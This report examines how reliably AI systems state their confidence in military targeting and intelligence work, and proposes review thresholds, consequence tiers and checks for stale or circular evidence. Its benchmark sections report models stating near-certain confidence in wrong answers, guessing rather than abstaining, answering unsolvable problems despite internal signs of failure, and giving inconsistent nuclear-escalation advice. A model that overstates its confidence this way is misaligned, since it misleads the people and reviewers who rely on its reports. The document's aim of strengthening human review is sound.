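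ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who picks one of the four options at random and honestly states 25 percent.

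Results are less encouraging for longer work with documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, wrote a folder of fictional financial papers and asked models from six companies 41 questions about them, three times each. Given only the relevant papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90 percent confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5 percent, but 82.9 percent of the answers were right. When Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90 percent confidence, its average was 94.5 percent, and 94.8 percent of those answers were right. When it had the whole folder to search, its accuracy on answers with that level of confidence fell to 88.9 percent, while its stated confidence barely changed.

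The test is small, and its author works for a company that plans to extend it to defence staff work. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong, which makes the models look more overconfident than they were. Models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, although the average correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.21 under provisional new marks. Agreement between two companies' models is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent witnesses.

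Inaccurate probability estimates may still be useful for ranking cases. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. Its average forecast for the 87 problems kept for the main analysis was 62 percent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10 percent). It solved four of the 17 problems it rated highest (24 percent) and five of the other 70 (7 percent). Someone with time for only 17 problems would therefore have done well to start with the ones it rated highest.

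A system's stated confidence may not even rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence also differed so much between models that a stated figure mainly reflected which model had answered. A model that reports 95 percent confidence is therefore not necessarily more likely to be right than another that reports 80 percent.

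Reliability also depends on the subject. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave models the news available at 11 moments in the first days of the Iran war and asked them what would happen next. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many actors. If staff have checked a model's confidence only on fuel supplies, they still know little about whether to trust its confidence on what a new Supreme Leader will do.

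Instead of asking a language model how sure it is, an operator may be able to use the probabilities it computes for every possible next word as it writes. Probability spread across many words is a sign of uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that this spread separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does. Companies that sell access to the largest models often withhold these probabilities, but a military that runs a model on its own hardware can read them.

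### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess confidently when unsure because the tests used to evaluate them reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this scoring. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will produce models that guess.

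Their remedy is to name a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90 percent, an error costs nine points. A model that is 80 percent sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or minus one point, and does better to abstain. A staff could put the same sentence in its own instructions to a model, although the right target depends on what errors and delays cost, which is a question of where to set the review threshold.

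Training also adds to the problem. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers refine it by rewarding answers that people prefer, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before this refinement and less so afterwards.

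Models have quickly become better at abstaining since then. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual quiz that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalise abstention. In November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On a later version without the easiest questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 67. It answered 79 percent of questions correctly, so its score implies that it answered about 12 percent wrongly. When it did not get a question right, it therefore gave a wrong answer more than half of the time instead of declining or answering in part. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer in only 4 percent of such cases, the lowest rate of any model. Readers need to consider accuracy alongside this rate, since a model can lower it by declining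 almost every question, and the third-lowest rate belongs to a very small model.

A quiz of this kind uses questions with known answers, but in military work the available documents may not contain the answer, as when a cargo manifest is too vague to identify a part. Research from 2025 found that models were weak at declining to answer such questions. According to a summary by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, *AbstentionBench* (2025) showed that training a model to reason at length can make it worse at this. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models answered problems that had no solution even when their internal activity indicated there was none. Newer models may do better, but a good score on a quiz about known facts does not show that they do.

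### Asking the same question again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The more the answers vary over ten runs, the more likely it is that each one is a guess. Agreement is hard to count when the answers are sentences, because "parts for a centrifuge" and "centrifuge components" mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a measure called semantic entropy. Their program groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups, using the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If six of ten readings of a manifest identify the cargo as centrifuge parts, three as pump parts and one as machine tools, the entropy is about 1.3 bits, compared with zero if all ten agreed.

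In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested how consistently five models gave military advice. They presented a fictional crisis over Taiwan and collected 20 recommendations at a time for the American president. They scored each pair of answers from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones, treating 0.25 as the point where the meaning differs. All five models gave advice that differed in substance from one run to the next. The researchers also switched off the randomness and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, this could alter the advice more than the randomness had. An officer who repeats an identical prompt with the randomness off will therefore see consistent answers, but rewording the prompt might change them.

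Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) posed expert-written scenarios to eight more recent models from the United States and China, five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the options ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of these prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 78 percent of the nuclear answers came from prompts on which it had also given a non-nuclear one. A staff officer who asked only once would not have known that the model also gave the other answer.

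Repeating a question takes little effort, so a staff could make it routine before relying on a model's advice. Repetition exposes guesses but misses consistent errors, such as a model misreading a cargo code the same way all ten times. Consistent advice is also not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on escalation, with full agreement on 72 percent of prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. These scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark can measure how stable the advice was but not whether it was good.

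### A calibrated system with a stale record

All of these methods measure doubt about the answer given the inputs, but they do not test the inputs. For example, a system might match buildings in new satellite images to entries in a target database and state 95 percent confidence in each match. Testers check 1,000 matches against the database and find 950 correct, so the system is perfectly calibrated against the database. But if 6 percent of the entries are stale records for buildings that have since become schools, clinics or homes, only about 893 of the outputs correctly state what the building is now. The test counted about 57 wrong outputs as correct because the testers used the same database as their answer key.

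If the developers discover this and lower every figure to 89 percent, the system becomes calibrated against the real world as well. But it still gives the school the same 89 percent as the barracks next door, because nothing in its inputs distinguishes them. Calibration describes a group of outputs, so the system can be wrong about a single building even when its figures are accurate for the group. At Minab, where American records still listed a school as a military site, a well-calibrated match would have confirmed that the missiles were aimed at the listed building without revealing that it was a school.

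The geometry experiment contains a harmless example of the same mistake. Khaitan and colleagues report that a search of recent papers found published solutions to five of the problems the model had listed as open. The model's forecasts were about its chances of finding a proof, so no adjustment to them would have revealed that the list was out of date.

A useful confidence statement should therefore include a number and say what it covers, such as the type of vehicle but not who is inside. It should also give the date of the newest evidence behind each part of the claim and list what the system looked for and did not find. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as Intelligence Community Directive 203, already directs human analysts to note the causes of their uncertainty, including the type and amount of information, how up to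 date it is, and any gaps in knowledge. Applying the same duty to software is only a proposal.

### From a number to a word

Commanders often receive a probability as a word in a briefing. The directive fixes what the words mean in American intelligence products and offers two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
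| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

A miscalibrated detector gives the commander the wrong word. A briefing would describe the 200 detections with a stated confidence of 90 percent as "very likely" launchers, when their record supports only "likely". The bands are also so wide that "likely" covers both 56 percent and 79 percent, a difference that may matter a great deal to an officer deciding whether to fire.

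Allies use other scales. The British probability yardstick also has seven steps, but it leaves gaps between them so that analysts do not argue over borderline cases. "Unlikely" on the British scale means roughly 25 to 35 percent, and "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50. A 42 percent chance that civilians are in a building is therefore "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. A combined headquarters that passes along the words without the numbers can make the same estimate look like a different level of risk.

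Fixed definitions do not ensure that readers apply them. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in 2009 with sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has a similar table. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to the middle of the scale than the panel intended, taking "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable, even when they had the table to consult. Printing the number range beside the word brought their readings closer to the intended ones. The readers were members of the public, and officers who use the terms daily may do better. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran experiments with national security professionals in 2017 to test the common worry that exact percentages make decision-makers reckless. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This is a good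 reason to keep the percentage next to the word, provided that the system has a track record of accurate percentages. People can also trust a precise figure more than they should, which affects how reviewers use it.

### Stating analytic confidence separately

A commander cannot tell from a probability alone how solid the evidence for it is. American intelligence officers have tried for half a century to report both the probability and the strength of the evidence. According to Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can*, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters do. In 1976 the agency experimented with a percentage for the probability and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but it later dropped the experiment.

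Under the current directive, an analyst must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as the probability of an event. According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, the rule came about because senior readers complained that sentences combining the two confused them. After it took effect in 2015, agencies still disagreed about what a confidence level measures. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Many products seemed to default to "moderate". The paper reports complaints and internal debate and does not test how readers performed, but it comes from inside the system that wrote the rule.

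The paper also shows that the two judgments are not fully independent. In its example, it is plausible to say with moderate confidence that a fictional country will "probably" invade its neighbour, but nonsensical to say with low confidence that the country will "almost certainly" invade. Weak evidence cannot support a near-certain claim. A reviewer can use this to check machine output quickly. If the screen shows 97 percent and the only evidence is one old image and an unverified database entry, the 97 percent must refer to something narrower than the claim the commander is about to act on.

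Software can supply the facts that analytic confidence depends on, such as the number of sources and their dates, but a person has to weigh them because the system cannot identify which of its inputs are false. For the detector in the worked case, the reviewer might read: "The vehicle is likely a launcher (75 percent, based on 200 checked detections in clear weather). Analytic confidence is low, because the only image is 11 days old and the weather was hazy." The first sentence is based on the system's track record, and an analyst supplies the second. With both, the reviewer can see that a new image would help more than running the same software again.

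## Deciding which outputs go to a person

A staff will not have enough reviewers to check every output, but if it checks none, it will act on every error the software makes. A review threshold determines which outputs go to a person. Engineers who build machines to read printed text have used such thresholds for more than half a century, but using them in targeting software is still a proposal.

### The routing formula

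Suppose the software recommends an action, and p is the probability that the action is right. A wrong action costs L, a review costs r, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors put in front of them. The expected cost of acting without review is

(1 − p) × L

With a review, the unit always pays r, and the errors that reviewers miss still do their damage:

r + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

Acting without review is cheaper when the first figure is smaller than the second, which is when

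p > 1 − r/(dL)

Suppose the harm from a wrong action is 1,000 times the burden of a review. If reviewers catch every error, skipping review makes sense only when p, the probability that the output is correct, exceeds 99.9 percent. If they catch half, the threshold drops to 99.8 percent, because a weaker review is worth less. Reviewers who only reread the record that misled the software will catch almost no errors, and the formula then favours skipping the review altogether, but the sensible response is to improve it.

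Reviewers can also stop sound actions, which the formula leaves out. If they wrongly block 5 percent of correct recommendations, and each blocked action costs 20 units, the average cost of a review rises by about one unit and the threshold again falls to about 99.8 percent.

L is the hardest number to choose because it measures harm, such as the destruction of a school, in the same units as an analyst's time. An officer who sets L at 100 instead of 1,000 lowers the threshold to 99 percent, and no test of the software can show which value is right. A detector's score for one label can't serve as the probability p, because p must cover the whole action.

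A unit can also hold the action. Suppose p is 90 percent, L is still 1,000 and reviewers catch half of the errors. The average loss is 100 if the unit acts at once and 51 if it reviews first. If waiting a day for an image that would settle the matter brings a loss of 20, waiting is the best choice. Waiting does little harm when the target is a building, but it may do more harm than a wrong strike when the target is a launcher about to fire.

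The law may forbid an action that the formula would allow. An attacker must verify targets as far as feasible and treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, even when the average outcome is favourable.

### Why a high threshold can rarely be verified

To use a threshold of 99.9 percent, a unit has to know that fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs above it are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no errors in n test cases would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent only after about 3,000 cases, so the unit needs that many without an error to be 95 percent confident. If one error occurs, it needs about 4,700 cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73 percent chance of producing none in a test of 313 prompts.

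If a system handles n test cases without an error, its true error rate is probably below 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Combined with the routing formula, and assuming reviewers would catch every error, this means n error-free cases justify skipping review only when the harm from a wrong action is less than n/3 times the burden of a review. With 200 such cases, the limit is about 67 times, which might be enough to skip review for filing photographs but not for strikes.

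The cases must also be independent. Fifty pictures of one parked launcher are closer to one case than to fifty. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with laser sensors that detect cars. They chose an uncertainty threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, and used it unchanged in another, such as rain. When they counted each continuous recording as one case, neither of their two public datasets was large enough to show that the detector met any of the error limits. When they counted every frame separately, they found thresholds, but some broke the limit at long distance and in rain. The thresholds that still met the limit after conditions changed also rejected most of the correct detections.

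### The reject rule and its price

The mathematics comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that recognise printed characters. He derived the rule in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a character instead of naming it when the probability of the most likely label is below 1 − t, where t is the penalty for a rejection relative to the penalty for an error. Rejected characters go to a second scan or to "manual inspection". If reviewers catch every error, the routing formula gives the same threshold, with t = r/L.

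Chow worked through an example with two equally common classes that a machine separates by a single measurement. Suppose the classes are launchers and fuel lorries, the measurement follows a bell curve for each, and the two averages are three standard deviations apart. His equations then give these results:

| Confidence required | Share sent to a person | Errors left, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
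| none | 0% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 51% | 0.12% |
| 99.9% | 79% | 0.007% |

Reviewing the first fifth of the cases sent to a person removes most of the errors. After that, removing each further error takes more reviews. At a threshold of 90 percent, the unit reviews about ten borderline cases for each extra error it removes, and about 1,000 at 99.9 percent.

These figures assume that the machine's probabilities are correct. When they are not, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), which proposes a separate threshold for each class. A detector that is overconfident about launchers but not about lorries would need a higher threshold for launchers. But small inaccuracies far from the threshold do no harm. With a threshold of 80 percent, it makes no difference whether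 the true probability is 88 or 96 percent, according to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). Testers with few verified cases should therefore concentrate on scores near the threshold.

Instead of starting from costs, a unit can set either the highest acceptable error rate or the share of cases the machine must handle. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes both approaches. A headquarters with ten reviewers and no stated policy ends up setting the machine's share, because any case the reviewers can't get to goes through without review.

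A factory inspection system shows how a threshold chosen by intuition can waste reviewers' time. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), software classified 270 test images of surface defects and sent the 237 (88 percent) with confidence below 90 percent to a person. It made no errors on the other 33, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9 percent. Its only two errors were among the 14 images with confidence below 60 percent. A threshold of 60 percent would have caught both and left 256 images to the software, but because that threshold is picked after seeing the answers, these results probably overstate how well it would work on new images.

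### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends only on the machine's confidence. Since 2018, researchers have developed a method called learning to defer, in which a program also estimates how well the person will do. It hands over a case when the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine. If a classifier is 70 percent sure of its label for a smoky image and analysts get such images right 60 percent of the time, the classifier keeps the case. The comparison is fair only if the estimate for the analyst accounts for other sources the analyst can check, such as a second sensor or a public map.

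People's accuracy also changes during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, who correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy patients in the early morning but 72 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a program that tracks whether a reviewer's recent answers were right and sends that reviewer fewer cases when accuracy drops. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed versions that ignored time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models people who warm up and then tire over 100 or 200 cases. Dividing the work between person and machine was more accurate than leaving all of it to either.

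Both teams simulated the reviewers, so their results show that the method can work if real reviewers tire in roughly the assumed way. When a reviewer tires, the programs give more cases to the machine. For a strike, a unit should replace the reviewer instead.

Most deferral rules come from records of past cases with known answers, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes, and a new war has few of these at first. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) designed a program that learns during use, but it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. If the program starts accepting answers at a certain confidence level too early, it stops sending those cases to the expert and gets no evidence that could correct the mistake. It therefore assumes the worst about any confidence level with few reviewed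 cases. A military unit could get some of the same protection by sending a random sample of high-confidence outputs to a reviewer.

Handing a case to a person can also affect how that person judges it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. On the diagnoses that the software tended to get wrong, the clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time without AI, 50 percent when they saw its predictions, and 55 percent when it withheld them and displayed "the model defers to you". But when the predictions were withheld, the clinicians failed to treat 42 percent of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 percent without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though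 they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. An analyst might make the same mistake when a system abstains on a building, so the screen should show why the case has come to a person.

### Confidence, consequence or type of warning

Routing outputs by confidence takes little extra work because the software already produces a confidence score. But it fails when the software is confidently wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also stresses this limit. Saketos and colleagues had two small language models answer each question in a set of medical exams 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. A router that treated full agreement as certainty would have sent none of the wrong answers in these cases to a person.

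Routing outputs by type of warning makes better use of reviewers, because they differ in which problems they can resolve. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a case fits more than one label, from novelty, where it resembles little in the training data. An ambiguous vehicle calls for a sharper image or an imagery specialist. A novel one should go to somebody who knows what new equipment or decoys the enemy has, and its image should also go to the developers. An alert about a stale record should go to the office that maintains the entry, since an imagery analyst may be unable to correct it.

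Conformal prediction can sort these cases automatically by the set of labels it assigns to each one. For problems with two possible labels, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat a set with both labels as ambiguity and an empty set as novelty, and accept only sets with a single label. The accepted answers are less reliable than the overall guarantee suggests. Suppose the sets contain the right label 95 percent of the time, half of them contain both labels and none are empty. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so all the errors fall among the single-label sets, and 10 percent of those are wrong.

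Neither method helps if the software raises no warning and reports high confidence, so the most serious actions need a rule that applies whatever the confidence score. Two proposals include such a rule. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would require human approval for every recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further, proposing that a person carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting.

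The case for such a rule is that the formula requires more confidence when an error would do more harm, and fewer units can prove that they have it. Errors also tend to come in groups. One outdated database can put dozens of wrong buildings on a list, each with an excellent match score, so the total loss may be far larger than the average loss from a single error.

If reviewers check every serious case and nearly all the outputs are correct, they may stop looking closely, which lowers d. This is a reason to give them fewer cases and more time for each, but it does not make the score more reliable.

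An output's consequence tier should depend on what the action would do if the output were wrong. Any strike on a building belongs in the top tier, even if the record lists it as an empty warehouse, because that description may be false, as it was at Minab.

The following tiers are an illustration. The percentages and sample sizes are invented, and no armed force is known to use them.

| Tier | Example of an output | When it goes to a person | If nobody is free |
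|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Easily reversed | Sorting drone images by subject | Random sample of 1 in 50 | Continue |
| 2. Affects later work | Moving an enemy unit on the shared map | Confidence below 95%, any warning, and 1 in 20 of the rest | Display it as unconfirmed |
| 3. Others will rely on it | An intelligence report, or a site added to the target list | Always, one reviewer | Hold |
| 4. May kill people or start a wider conflict | A strike, or boarding a foreign ship | Always, two reviewers and an authorised person | Hold, unless a named commander signs a waiver |

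CSET recommends that commanders set criteria for using such software according to context and risk, and prepare their forces to change its settings as risk tolerance changes. This flexibility suits the lower two tiers. In the upper two, changing the settings should require a waiver, because a commander under pressure could otherwise remove the review when it matters most.

### How many cases reviewers can handle

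If ten reviewers split 1,000 cases over a 12-hour shift with no breaks, they have an average of 7.2 minutes per case. A single reviewer would have 43 seconds.

Tiers help if some cases have more serious consequences than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are possible strikes, and two reviewers spend 20 minutes each on every one, which takes 4,000 minutes. Another 300 cases get ten minutes from one reviewer, which takes 3,000 more. The remaining 200 minutes are enough to spot-check 20 of the other 600 cases. If all 1,000 cases are possible strikes, tiers save no time. Two 20-minute reviews of each would take 40,000 minutes, a day's work for 56 reviewers.

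Even these figures are optimistic, because cases do not arrive evenly. Suppose they reach one reviewer at random and take six minutes on average, with wide variation. By the standard queueing formula, a new case waits about six minutes if the reviewer is busy half of the time, and 54 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time. A staff that plans to use every minute of its reviewers' time will have tired reviewers and long queues by midday.

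Saketos and colleagues calculated that a cost-minimising program lowers its review threshold as the queue grows, because each additional case delays all those behind it and so raises the true cost of a review. When the queue is full, the machine's answer goes out unreviewed. In the routing formula, raising r from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold from 99.9 to 99 percent. This may be reasonable for customer questions, but a targeting staff that followed the same logic would check least on the heaviest day of bombing. An overflowing queue in the upper tiers should therefore stop actions instead of releasing them unreviewed.

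The commander then has three ways to clear the backlog. One is to add reviewers. If each of the 1,000 cases takes one reviewer ten minutes, ten reviewers can finish 720 in a 12-hour shift, and four more would cover the rest. But trained people are scarce, and replacements who do not know the region will catch fewer errors, which lowers d just as the workload peaks.

Narrowing the list means dropping 280 cases. It makes more sense for the commander to judge which targets' destruction would contribute least to the operation, and drop those, than for software to drop the ones with the lowest scores. A high score may rest on a false record, and an uncertain target may be the most important one.

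Slowing the tempo leaves the list intact and moves the last 280 cases to the second day. How much the delay matters depends on which cases wait. Mobile launchers may be gone by morning, so they should go to the front of the queue, while fixed sites can usually wait. A staff also needs to keep some reviewers free for cases that arise with only minutes to spare, even if those reviewers sit idle for part of the shift.

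## Checking old, missing and contradictory intelligence

Suppose a targeting program lists a building as a weapons store with 91 percent confidence and cites five items in support. To judge how well those items support the conclusion, the reviewer has to date every item, trace it to its origin, grade the source and the content separately, list what is missing, and search for evidence that would rule out the conclusion. Intelligence services already date, trace and grade reports from their own informants. Requiring all five steps, in this order, for an AI output is a proposal.

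In this invented case, the reviewer finds the following:

| Item on the screen | Date displayed | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Target database entry | Last month | A clerk corrected a spelling last month; the label comes from an image taken eleven years ago |
| Informant's report | Three weeks ago | The informant last saw the building eight months ago |
| Allied service's report | Two weeks ago | It repeats the same informant |
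| Summary by a language model | Yesterday | The model wrote it from the two reports above |
| Drone image | Four days ago | Two lorries stand outside, with no markings |

The five recent items draw on only one very old image, one informant and one new picture that could show a weapons store, a bakery or a school taking a delivery.

### Dates and expiry

The date of the last observation shows how current a label is. If a database displays the date of the last edit instead, fixing a spelling mistake can make an eleven-year-old label look new.

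Old labels become wrong as sites change use. A unit can estimate c, the fraction of sites of a given kind that change use each year, by rechecking a random sample of old entries and counting how many are wrong. An entry that was correct when an analyst made it is still correct after n years with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. If c is 2 percent, that probability is 80 percent after eleven years. The same formula can set an expiry date. To keep the probability above 95 percent, someone must recheck the site within two and a half years, and to keep it above 99 percent, within six months. Mobile equipment needs a much shorter limit. If half of all launchers leave their position within six hours, at a steady rate, the probability that a launcher is still where it was seen falls below 95 percent after 27 minutes.

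If each site in a database of 10,000 fixed sites must be checked every six months, that makes 20,000 checks a year. At ten minutes each, the checks take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two analysts working full time, not counting the work of supplying new pictures.

Officials reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike, so a warning that staff can dismiss is not enough. An expired entry should drop off the strike list until someone attaches a new observation or a commander signs a waiver. The person renewing it should have to attach the picture itself, because otherwise staff will end up renewing entries by just typing in today's date.

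### Origins, links and labels

To trace an item, the reviewer follows it back to the picture, intercepted signal or eyewitness it came from. An informant's report, an allied report and a summary may all lead back to one person. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. Language models make it easier for this to happen, because they can reword a claim so thoroughly that it no longer looks like a copy.

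Tracing also depends on whether the reviewer can see what other offices know. The Decoder reports that at least two American intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative target database, and that in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old. For a link to work, every site needs one number that all systems share. When an analyst writes a note against that number in any system, the note should open a query on the target entry, and the query should stay open until a named person resolves it and gives a reason. Without that last rule, notes that are ignored now would still be ignored after the systems were linked. Older notes may identify a site by coordinates or by a foreign name with several spellings, so software would have to suggest matches for a person to confirm.

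Text written by a language model needs a label that stays attached when the text is copied. The label should name the model and its version, identify the documents the model had, and mark each statement that no person has checked against them. A cover notice such as "AI helped to prepare this report" gives a reviewer little useful information, and readers will stop noticing it once every report carries one. In the case of the Chinese ship, the label belonged on the sentence that identified the cargo. Labelling individual sentences is a proposal. Approved software can attach labels automatically, but an analyst who retypes a chatbot's answer can still leave them out.

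### Grading the source and the content

NATO forces grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the content:

| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

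Source reliability and information credibility are graded separately because a reliable source can pass on a rumour and an unreliable one can be right. An F for reliability means only that nobody yet knows how reliable the source is. Many versions of the scale define a 1 for credibility as "confirmed by other sources", so a reviewer who has not traced those sources may give a 1 to a claim that one person made twice.

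Readers still have to decide how much weight to give a grade. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, cite a survey of 82 intelligence experts. On average, the experts put the chance that information is true at 93 percent for a report graded A1, 61 percent for C3 and 53 percent for F3. If sources report correctly at those rates, whether the claim is true or false, an A1 report is about 13 times as likely when its claim is true as when it is false (0.93 divided by 0.07). The factor is about 1.6 for a C3 report and 1.1 for an F3 report, which therefore provides almost no information. It would take six independent C3 reports to outweigh one A1 report. The survey recorded what experts think the grades mean, so a service would have to check past A1 reports to learn how often they are true.

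Intelligence services designed the scale for people, and applying it to software is a proposal. A reviewer could grade a detector on its record of checked detections, and should give it an F if it has no such record, however high its stated confidence. When a chatbot reads a cargo manifest, the reviewer should grade the manifest and check that the chatbot read it correctly, because the manifest, not the chatbot, is the source on the cargo.

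### What is missing, and what would disqualify the target

Missing evidence counts only if someone has looked for it. Suppose guards appear in 80 percent of images of active weapons stores and in 5 percent of images of other buildings. Guards would be absent from 95 percent of images of other buildings and 20 percent of images of active stores, so their absence is nearly five times as likely in an image of another building. But if no recent image covers the entrance, the absence of guards in the file is not evidence of how the building is used. The reviewer's list should separate "looked and did not find" from "did not look" and give the date of each search.

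For the weapons store, the list might include a picture taken on a weekday morning, any sign of who works there, and local people's name for the building. An AI system can draft such a list if a person has written down what a complete file contains.

After mostly checking whether the evidence supports the label, the reviewer finishes by looking for evidence against it. Before searching, the reviewer writes down what would take the building off the list, such as a school's website, a clinic's telephone number or children at the gate. Deciding this first makes it harder to explain away an awkward finding later. For a fixed site, the search can start with the address in the local language.

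### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule turns the graded items into a probability. The reviewer starts with the odds before the new evidence and multiplies them by how many times likelier that evidence would be if the site were military than if it were civilian:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if military) / P(evidence if civilian)

Suppose one in five buildings of this kind in the area is military, so the odds are 1 to 4. Three reports identify one such building as military, and each report is five times as likely if the building is military as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the odds become 1 × 5 × 5 × 5 to 4, or 125 to 4, a probability of 97 percent. If all three repeat one source, the factor of five applies only once, and the odds are 5 to 4, a probability of 56 percent.

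Of 100 such buildings, 20 are military and 80 are civilian. Suppose the informant would report half of the military ones as military and, by mistake, a tenth of the civilian ones. That makes ten correct reports and eight false ones, so 56 percent of the reports are right. Repeating a report in other documents doesn't make it more likely to be right. Real cases often fall between copied and fully independent reports, as when two informants visited separately but had heard the same rumour. If the second and third reports each double the odds that the building is military, the odds rise from 10:8 to 40:8, a probability of 83 percent.

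An old record might leave the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of a military site, as the eleven-year-old label did at a change rate of 2 percent a year. A new image then shows playground lines. If such lines appear at half of the civilian buildings the site might be and at one in 100 military sites, they are 50 times more likely at a civilian building. The odds of a military site fall to 4 to 50, a probability of about 7 percent.

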